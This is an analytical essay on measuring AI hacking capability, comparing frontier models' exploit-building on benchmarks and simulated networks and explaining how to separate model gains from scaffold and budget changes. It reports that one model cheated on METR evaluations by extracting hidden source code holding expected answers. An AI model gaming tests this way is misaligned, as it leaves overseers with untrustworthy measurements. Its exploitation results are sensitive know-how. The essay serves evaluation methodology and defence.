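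Anthropic says the search found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, 17 years old, let anyone on the internet take over a FreeBSD machine running a common file-sharing service.

Carlini and colleagues compared how well Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit software flaws. Opus 4.6 had built working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview built 181. In another test, each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

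After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model couldn't exploit any of the flaws that an attacker could reach from another machine. However, it did build exploits for attackers who already had an account on the computer.

Anthropic used the same simple scaffold as in its earlier searches, and it says it did not train the model specifically for hacking. If so, the leap didn't come from a new scaffold or specialised fine-tuning. The size of the search could still explain part of it. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

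### Exploitation under a fixed protocol

AISI, which is outside the company, measures time horizons with a consistent protocol. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends AISI had estimated, a doubling every 8 months in its November 2025 estimate and every 4.7 months in its February 2026 estimate. Every model had the same token limit and a simple scaffold, so a larger token budget can't explain the rise.

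The size of the leap depends on which trend you measure it against. Over the roughly 16 months from late 2024, where the February estimate starts, to April 2026, a horizon grows fourfold if it doubles every 8 months, as the November estimate had it, and about elevenfold if it doubles every 4.7 months, as the February estimate had it. Part of the apparent leap over the November trend was therefore faster growth that had begun earlier. AISI could not tell whether the rest was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

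Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

If the same 7-month lead applied to AISI's time horizons, which double every 4.7 months, it would multiply them by 2^(7/4.7), or about 2.8. The ends of the interval would give factors of 1.6 and 6.8. A more generous test protocol could produce a lead of this size without any change in the model. Epoch AI took its scores from many sources, which used different scaffolds and budgets, so its result is more convincing alongside tests that kept these the same.

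In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with all its normal defences switched on. Every model got a description of the flaw, the code that fixed it, the same six tools and up to 300 turns, each made up of a round of thinking and one action. Mythos Preview was able to run its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, while none of the eight public models could do so on any.

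Better scaffolding did little to close the gap. Lee and Brumley also coached models during the run and tested them in their developers' own coding scaffolds. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to run its own code in any of these conditions, and it did so on a single flaw.

Pass/fail scoring doesn't explain the gap either, because the benchmark records 16 abilities along the way, and the public models were already far behind before the last step. They routinely reached the flawed code and made the program crash, and some gained limited control over the engine's memory. But only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain an attack on the engine, and it did so for only one flaw.

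The comparison is imperfect. Limiting turns doesn't equalise the number of tokens used, since one model may think for longer in each turn. The software flaws were also public, so a newer model could have seen more about them in training. Anthropic also describes exploits for previously unreported flaws, which memory can't explain, but outsiders can't yet check most of those.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller lead over GPT-5.5. Models had two hours for each of 898 real flaws, with common defences in the targets and the models' own safeguards switched off.

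| Model | Scaffold | Working exploits | Average time per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 67 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 54 | 104 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 120 | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 102 minutes |

The advance was larger for Anthropic than for the field as a whole. With the same scaffold and time limit, Mythos Preview built about ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6. That supports Anthropic's claim, but Opus 4.6 was a weak baseline. Mythos Preview built only about three times as many as GPT-5.4 and 1.3 times as many as GPT-5.5. For flaws in the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 built 22 exploits and Mythos Preview built 12.

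The two-hour limit may have held Mythos Preview back, since it used more of that time than GPT-5.5 did. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was wide on a fully defended browser engine and narrow on targets with defences switched off, which suggests its main advantage was getting past strong protections. But the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scaffolds.

An older model, Opus 4.6, already had some of this ability. According to Carlini and colleagues, an outside company had shown that it could exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit with no help after the first request. The gain may have been modest for a team of experts, but people without their skills could now get a working exploit too. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for exploits in the evening and had one by morning.

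### How checkpoints and full scores hid the gap

GPT-5.5 was already available to the public, and on several tests it looked about as capable as Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, this is partly because some of the published scores came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version under the same name in April.

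AISI's results for two checkpoints on its simulated networks show the difference.

| Attack completed | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", a company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| "Cooling Tower", an industrial control network | Never | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

Anyone who compared the earlier checkpoint with GPT-5.5 would have rated them equal on both networks. Giving the earlier and later checkpoints the same name hid part of a real jump in hacking ability.

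Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely. If two models were equally likely to complete "The Last Ones", a particular one of them would still beat the other by at least 6 to 3 nearly one time in five. "Cooling Tower" adds to the evidence, because no other model had completed it. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in "Cooling Tower" before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could handle such equipment.

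Saturated tests, on which the best models score close to the maximum, also hid the gap. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview had almost no room to improve on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, or on CyberGym, where models must trigger known flaws. A test can be saturated below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty, and Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became much clearer when ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out in May.

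### What cheaper models can find

The case for an elicitation effect is stronger for discovering flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests by AISLE, the company Fort founded to find and fix software flaws with AI. AISLE isolated the function containing the FreeBSD flaw and showed it to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted the flaw from a single request, without tools. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one model recovered it fully, and another recovered it partly.

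These models didn't have to find the right function first. FreeBSD's kernel has millions of lines of code, and picking out the few that matter is a large part of finding a flaw. The OpenBSD prompt also told the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to that flaw. Fort acknowledges that the tests didn't involve searching a whole program, but argues that a well-designed scaffold can narrow the search in the same way.

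False alarms are a more serious problem, because a model that called every function dangerous would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. After a critic raised the issue, AISLE showed six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version but also in 12 of 18 on the repaired version, so a warning was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present.

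Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model raises false alarms at the same rate. It would flag all ten flaws along with about 6,660 harmless functions. The true rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function looks much like a flawed one, but even a small fraction of that many false alarms would be more than a team of volunteers could check. One of the six models, GPT-OSS-120b, missed no flaws and raised no false alarms.

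*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the whole files containing the two flaws. Each model ran eight times per file. None found either flaw in full, and the main finding pointed to the right function in only 1 of 40 runs on the OpenBSD file and 2 of 40 on the FreeBSD file. When given just the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the kind of FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw once.

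This shows how much the isolated code helped AISLE's models, but older models may still have been able to find the flaws without it. Anthropic ran its scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, spread across many files. If an older model found the flaw in 1% of tries, it would have an 8% chance of finding it at least once in eight tries and a 95% chance in 300. Semgrep also used a simple prompt and did not run Mythos Preview under the same conditions.

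AISLE then built a scanner to search without hints. In *System Over Model*, Fort explains that the scanner has a cheap model write a short security briefing on each file, look for flaws, and then check its own findings over several rounds. Given the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, five of six models found it in at least two of three runs. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly flagged the repaired function all three times in the earlier test. With the scanner, the same model correctly reported no such flaw in the repaired file in all three runs, so the improvement came from the system around the model.

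AISLE also scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100 in total. The FreeBSD scan left hundreds of findings, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising. Some were real, unfixed bugs, including one that the maintainer of the affected code confirmed. Fort reports no comparable success in finding the OpenBSD flaw again.

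In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar reports trying the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both at first seemed to miss the known flaw. When the researcher repeated the scan of the relevant file, one model found the flaw 17 times out of 17. With the other, the finding survived the checking stage in 11 of 14 further tries. A tester who had stopped after one run would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't find the flaw.

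Repetition did not eliminate the false alarms. One model's first run left 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 to 5. When the researcher gave that stage the known flaw, the stage kept it every time.

Cheap models could therefore find at least the easier of Anthropic's two examples if they had a good system, repeated runs and someone to sort the results. Part of what looked new in April was an ability that few people had tried to draw out.

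### How much of the discovery record comes from spending?

The number of flaws people found did rise sharply. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about six weeks. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

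But these counts depend on how hard people looked as well as on how good the model was. Glasswing gave dozens of organisations a reason to search and credits to pay for it, and about 150 more joined in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic doesn't say how much computing power or staff time Mozilla used in each search, so we can't tell from the tenfold rise how much more the newer model would find with the same amount of searching.

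Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) flatly denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who writes the blog, reportedly advises AISLE. The post also criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Without them, Anthropic's claims are hard to check, but publishing flaws before anyone has fixed them would help attackers.

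The best-known disappointing result comes from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, agreed to let someone with access to Mythos scan the code with it. His blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) reports that the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

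Stenberg acknowledges that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find. Epoch AI suggests that they may already have found everything Mythos Preview would have. But flaws remained. A few weeks later, curl had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. Fort says that AISLE later received credit for six that Mythos had missed.

A single scan is weak evidence in either direction. Stenberg didn't choose the prompts or the budget, and Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings varied by as much as 30% between runs. The timing Stenberg describes is more informative, because the flood of high-quality, AI-assisted reports to curl began around March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Discovery was already improving quickly with tools anyone could use.

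By June, AISLE was claiming to match Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, but explicitly not at writing exploits. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three publicly credited FreeBSD vulnerabilities for each company. In OpenSSL's April release, AISLE was credited with five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had also reported. The projects' maintainers confirmed that these flaws were real. But the totals leave out unpublished findings and don't adjust for how much effort each company put in. They also compare AISLE's specialised system with Mythos in a simple scaffold, so they are weak evidence about the models themselves.

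Semgrep's later *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested for one kind of flaw, in which a web application lets users reach other people's data by changing an identifier. Mythos was right in 80% of its reports but found only 20 of the 144 known flaws, which put it 15th of 17 set-ups. Claude Opus 4.7 was right equally often and found about 70% more flaws.

That ranking may reflect the test as much as the model. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep also scored Mythos's answers by a different method than it used for the other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the comparison, found 6.5 times as many flaws when run with one scaffold as with another.

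Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in discovery may be in sorting real flaws from false ones. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated as serious, and 90.6% were real. Epoch AI thinks the model improves on earlier ones most by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Its skill at exploitation probably helps, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. But Anthropic's scaffold also includes a checking stage, and AISLE's experience shows that such a stage can greatly help even a much weaker model.

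Nobody has published a comparison in which Mythos Preview and an older model search the same code with equal budgets, equally good systems and the same rules for counting flaws. Until someone does, it will remain unknown how much of the discovery record is due to the model. The evidence for an advance in exploitation is stronger, because the advance appeared when both models had the same scaffold, tasks and limits on effort.

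## How can a tester tell a jump in the model from a jump in the testing?

The comparison still missing for Mythos Preview is an example of a general design in which a tester runs both the old and the new model under both the old and the new protocol. A published chart often includes only two of the four resulting scores, the old model's on the old test and the new model's on the new test. Readers can't tell from those two which change caused the rise.

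### Dividing a rise between the model and the protocol

Suppose an evaluator adopts a better scaffold and a larger token budget just as a new model comes out. The old model's time horizons below are invented, while the new model's match AISI's 2026 estimates for the best models on hacking tasks.

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| New model | 2 hours | 14 hours |

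The chart would show the horizon rising 28-fold, from 30 minutes to 14 hours, which is about 4.8 doublings (log2 of 28). With the other two scores, the evaluator can work out how much of that rise came from the model and how much came from the testing.

| Part of the rise | How to calculate it | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | New model against old, both under the old protocol | 4 | 2 |
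| Protocol | New protocol against old, both with the old model | 2 | 1 |
| Interaction | What remains: 28 ÷ (4 × 2) | 3.5 | 1.8 |

If the two changes had separate effects, the new model would reach 30 minutes × 4 × 2, or 4 hours, under the new protocol. It reaches 14 hours because it can do more than the old model with the same extra tokens and tools. Statisticians call the leftover factor of 3.5 an interaction, and it can't be credited to either change alone because it takes both to produce it. Similarly, an extra hour in an exam helps a student who knows the subject much more than one who doesn't.

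Two careful analysts could therefore report different jumps from the same table. Comparing the models under the old protocol gives 2 doublings, while comparing them under the new protocol, where the horizon rises from 1 hour to 14 hours, gives 3.8. At AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, those jumps equal about 9 and 18 months of progress. The second figure matters more if attackers will use the better scaffold and pay for the tokens. If the evaluator publishes all four scores, readers can calculate both jumps.

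If the jump came only from the change in testing, the old model would also reach 14 hours under the new protocol, and both models would score the same under the old protocol. If it came only from the model, the new model would reach 14 hours even under the old protocol.

The size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a scaffold raises one model's success rate from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 80%. Both rates double, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale, but the second model gains four times as many percentage points. Ratios suit time horizons because people already measure the growth of time horizons in doublings.

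The interaction is also the least certain part of the rise, because it combines the errors in all four scores. If each horizon has a standard error of 0.4 doublings and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 0.8, so an estimate of 1.8 is only just distinguishable from zero. Running both models on the same tasks reduces this uncertainty, because an unusually hard task then lowers all four scores together.

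### Running the old model on the new test

Testers can easily leave out the old model's score under the new protocol, because attention has moved to the new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows why the old model's score matters. Irregular had built a new benchmark, FrontierCyber, which gives models an attack goal on real, current software and devices, with no planted flaws and no hint of where to look. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database server and in several current phones. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit the database flaw.

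The previous model, GPT-5.5, had also identified the most severe flaws in the evaluation, so Irregular concluded that the ability was already present in the earlier generation. The two models also did about equally well on Irregular's shorter hacking exercises. Readers could easily have taken the newer model's result for a new level of danger.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with its predecessor, Sol. It gives a new score for Sol on the version of FrontierCyber used to test Astra, and Sol's other scores also differ from those in the first report.

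| Test | Sol, first report | Sol, second report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack exercises | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Astra's FrontierCyber score was about two and a half times Sol's on the same version of the test, but four times Sol's first score. On evasion, the second report puts the two models almost level, but Astra would appear four points worse if compared with Sol's first score. Irregular doesn't explain why Sol's scores changed. The sets of challenges had changed in size, and chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

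The evidence for a change in the model is strong. A gap of 52 challenges out of 226 is far too large to be due to luck, and Astra exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had not identified. The report doesn't specify whether the two models had the same scaffold and token limit, so better elicitation could still explain part of the gap.

### The Zero Energy network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) tests Sol and Astra, along with a newer version of Astra, on a simulated company network. In "The Last Ones", AISI had planted a route for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who also gives the results:

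| Model | Runs that solved the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results point to a change in the model. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for all three models, so refusals don't explain Sol's failures. Luck is also unlikely to explain the successes, since a model that solved the network three times in four would manage twelve in a row only about 3% of the time. AISI says both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its simulated networks before.

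The results don't establish that Sol lacks the ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The comparison is fair only if all three models had the same token budget and equally suitable scaffolds. Even then, a change in score from none to all doesn't measure the size of the improvement, because pass/fail scoring gives Sol zero whether it got stuck at the start or one step from the end.

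Thesis9 explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. In effect, they started as an attacker who already had a foothold. If Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain why Astra did better, but it could still have affected the size of the gap. Perhaps no model could have broken in from outside, in which case a correctly built test would have scored all three zero and hidden the difference between them. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

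AISI and Irregular used different tasks, and both found GPT-6 Astra far ahead of Sol, so the difference probably isn't due to a quirk of one test. Progress since April 2026, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", is harder to measure. Zero Energy is a harder test, but AISI can't say exactly how much harder, so comparing Mythos Preview's result on "The Last Ones" with Astra's on Zero Energy would mix a change of model with a change of test. Running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would help separate the two. AISI says it expects to test models from other developers.

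### Making the comparison fair

A tester who matches budgets must choose whether to match tokens, spending or hours. Equal token limits suit a comparison of what models do with the same amount of work. Equal spending may be more informative about attackers, who have to pay for the tokens they use, and it gives the cheaper model more tokens. Equal hours favour whichever model runs on faster computers. The choice can change the ranking of two closely matched models, but it is unlikely to reverse a result as lopsided as Zero Energy.

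Comparing models at matched budgets can still mislead if either model's capability curve is rising when the test stops. In the invented example, the new model's horizon is 4 times the old model's under the old protocol and 14 times under the new protocol, so no single figure describes how much better it is. If both curves have flattened, more tokens probably won't change the comparison. Otherwise the tester needs to report the gap at several budgets.

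To check a claim that an old model can't do something, the tester can give that model more help than the new one received. If the old model still fails, weak elicitation becomes a much less likely explanation for the gap. Lee and Brumley took this approach when they coached public models on browser flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited without coaching. For Zero Energy, a tester could give Sol a much larger budget and hints from a human expert.

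The scoring rules, including those on cheating, have to stay the same in all four tests. METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. If a tester counts such runs as successes for the new model but applied a stricter rule to the old one, the measured horizon could jump without any gain in skill. METR also thinks the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so a new protocol could change the cheating rate.

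Uneven effort by the testers is harder to spot. A team may spend weeks adapting a scaffold to a new model and only an afternoon checking the old one. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from 2025, gives the institute's researchers a checklist. They choose a suitable baseline and a type of analysis, then run a small pilot study. They also look for egregious failures and fix them, so that a broken tool isn't mistaken for a lack of ability.

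Under the checklist, researchers should report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Negative results also help testers judge jumps. If a new scaffold doesn't raise the old model's score, that is evidence that the old score was sound and that the jump came from the new model or from its better use of the scaffold. A team that publishes only successful elicitation would omit this evidence.

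Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high, because gains from tuning on particular tasks often shrink on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Testers explore with two to five tasks, tune the prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

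This protects against overfitting but leaves few tasks for measuring the final result. With 100 tasks, the final set might contain 25. A success rate of 50% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, large enough to hide a sizeable difference between two models. The guidance says the percentages are only a starting point, and a tester with thousands of tasks wouldn't need to use most of them for tuning.

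### Frozen and best-effort series

An evaluator who wants both a reliable trend and a realistic estimate of danger can keep two series of scores. In a frozen series, every model gets the same tasks, scaffold, budget and scoring. In a best-effort series, each model gets the best elicitation available at the time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly says that scoring should always be comparable, but that the right prompts and settings depend on whether the aim is to compare models under fixed conditions or to find out what a particular model can do.

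The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how far the two series can diverge. Models play unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out, and they score higher for using fewer actions. The official scaffold was deliberately simple and the same for every developer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

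OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found that settings had a large effect too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at best 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. These scores come from a semi-private set of games, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures for Sol on the public games. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

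The frozen series still shows a large improvement between models. On the semi-private games, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, both with the official scaffold, so the new memory features can't explain the rise. But the official scaffold lets models carry notes forward, and ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact. Astra may have scored higher partly because it copes better with lost memory, a skill that matters less in products that preserve the model's reasoning.

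The interaction is also harder to interpret when an old scaffold suits new models badly. In the invented example, the new model may gain sevenfold from the new protocol because it uses the extra tokens well, or because the old scaffold kept deleting its work. The tester can separate these explanations by fixing the memory problem first, with the budget unchanged, and then raising the budget. A new scaffold can also suit the old model badly, if it relies on features that the old model was never trained to use.

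The effect of one setting can also depend on another within the same protocol. With the standard scaffold, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the tester requested, but with OpenAI's memory features it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. Requesting less reasoning didn't reliably save money. With the standard scaffold, a run with no reasoning cost about $50,000, nearly twice as much as a run with the maximum.

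When an evaluator replaces a frozen protocol, it can connect the two series by running some models under both. One model isn't enough, because the new protocol can raise some models' scores more than others. In the invented example, it multiplies the new model's horizon by 7 but the old model's by only 2. An evaluator who applied the factor of 7 to the old model's score would get 3.5 hours instead of the 1 hour it actually reaches under the new protocol. The gap between the models would then look like 2 doublings instead of 3.8, hiding nearly half of the progress.

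### Where the design breaks down

Developers eventually withdraw old models, after which outsiders can't run them under a new protocol. An evaluator can prepare by trying each new scaffold on the outgoing model while it is still available. Open-weight models can also serve as permanent references, because a developer can't withdraw them. But if the reference model is much weaker than the best models, a new protocol may affect it differently.

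Good records help, but they can't replace a rerun. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full transcripts and record the exact model version, settings, test code and provider. Testers can later rescore the transcripts or check them for cheating. Even a model still on sale may have changed, because a provider can run it in a compressed form or with a shorter memory.

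Cost is another obstacle. Astra's best scores with the two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds together cost about $45,000, and that covers only one of the two models needed. If a new protocol changes three things, such as the scaffold, budget and feedback, testing every combination on two models takes 16 sets of runs. Many evaluators will have to settle for three of the four basic scores, and they can then separate the model's effect from the protocol's only by assuming that the two don't interact.

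A quicker check is to rerun both models on just the tasks that only the new one solved. Suppose each model solves every task half the time. After one attempt each, luck alone will make about a quarter of the tasks look like new abilities. On a second attempt, each model will solve about half of those tasks, and the apparent advantage will disappear. If the old model keeps failing while the new one keeps succeeding, the difference is probably real under that protocol.

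Even four precise scores can't reveal an ability that neither protocol brings out. If someone later finds a prompt that lets the old model match the new one, the apparent jump in the model was an elicitation gap. Agreement between evaluators gives limited protection against this error, because they may all miss the same abilities. Many use the same public testing software, and OpenAI gave METR a guide on setting up its Codex scaffold for outside assessors. Such help prevents basic mistakes but could also lead different testers to the same incomplete results. A team with its own specialised scaffold, or permission to fine-tune the old model, would provide a more independent check.

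## If the model did not change, did the danger really jump?

Suppose a tester runs both models under both protocols and finds that a new scaffold caused the entire jump in measured danger. Whether the jump was a false alarm depends on what "danger" means, because people use the word for at least four quantities, which can rise at different times.

Underlying ability is what the model could do under ideal elicitation, and measured ability is what tests show. Usable ability is what a particular actor, such as a criminal gang or a hospital's security team, can get from the model today, and harm is what happens to people as a result. Apollo Research similarly traces an AI system's effects on the world to its behaviour, its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for acting) and its absolute capabilities. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system's capabilities have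 an absolute limit, and its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit. For instance, a model may know how to use email but can't do so until someone gives it an account.

### How each quantity can jump while the others stay smooth

In the following invented example, developers release a better open-weight model every five months, and a criminal gang downloads each one. The first three columns of results are time horizons on hacking tasks.

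| Month | Underlying ability | Gang's usable ability | Measured ability | Successful attacks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 |
| 5 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 11 |
| 10 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 12 |
| 15 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 13 |
| 20 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours | 60 |
| 25 | 128 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours | 66 |

By month 10 the testers have built a better scaffold, which they keep private. Measured ability rises eightfold, while the other two horizons only double as usual. By month 15 the scaffold has leaked. The gang's ability quadruples, but the tests show an ordinary doubling because the testers were already using the scaffold. The gang needs a few months to organise itself, so attacks don't surge until month 20. In month 25 a new training method makes the model eight times as capable, but neither the testers nor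 the gang has a large enough token budget to notice.

A newspaper that followed the tests would have raised the alarm in month 10, when the gang was no further ahead than anyone expected, and missed the real jump in the gang's ability in month 15.

Something like this sequence happened in 2026. Scores on hacking tests leapt in April. By the summer, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but in late September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described much the same situation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Harm may therefore have been growing for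 a couple of months before the public heard about it.

The NCSC's explanation has more to do with scaffolds than with the strongest models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses using software frameworks built for testing defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Open models had also improved during the year, so the frameworks may not account for the whole rise. Still, ordinary attackers seem to have gained usable ability months after the best models' scores leapt, and by a different route. Soon afterwards, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC warned of a jump in what the models could do. That warning is consistent with a wave of attacks on old weaknesses, because a model's ability and the harm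 done with it are different quantities.

### "The ability was there all along"

On the view that danger is underlying ability, a new scaffold changes nothing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition that supports this view: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The definition comes from Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), which also distinguishes a general ability from success on one occasion. A baseball player who can hit home runs may still miss the next pitch, and a model that has an ability may still fail a test in a poor scaffold.

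This view is right that the latest round of training may have been nothing unusual. But saying an ability was "there all along" can mean only that the model had a very small chance of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which examines how models acquire reasoning skills, separates tasks on which a model's chance of success is practically zero from tasks on which it is clearly above zero, with a range between them where results vary a lot. If a model fails all of 128 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (3/128, at 95% confidence).

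Suppose the model's true success rate is 1 in 500. A tester who made 128 attempts would see no success about 77% of the time. A hacker with a program that checks each attempt could make 2,000 attempts, with a 98% chance of at least one success. Someone who wanted help with a biology experiment would have to try each answer in a laboratory, so the same success rate would be almost useless to them. Whether the model has a usable ability therefore depends on who is using it and how easily they can check the results.

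The skill of the person prompting the model also matters. An expert who writes detailed instructions for one task, or picks out the model's few good ideas, supplies part of the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding prompts that contain the missing ability, but the boundary is hard to draw in practice. If elicitation can include any amount of expert help, almost every ability counts as having been there all along. No evidence could then contradict the claim that progress is smooth, so the claim would not help anyone plan a defence.

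### "What matters is what people can do"

Danger depends on usable ability, which can jump even if the model stays the same. An attack does the same harm whether better training or a better scaffold made it possible. Training a leading model takes months and a great deal of computing power, but anyone can copy a published scaffold in minutes. A technique that spreads within weeks could therefore raise usable ability faster than a new model would.

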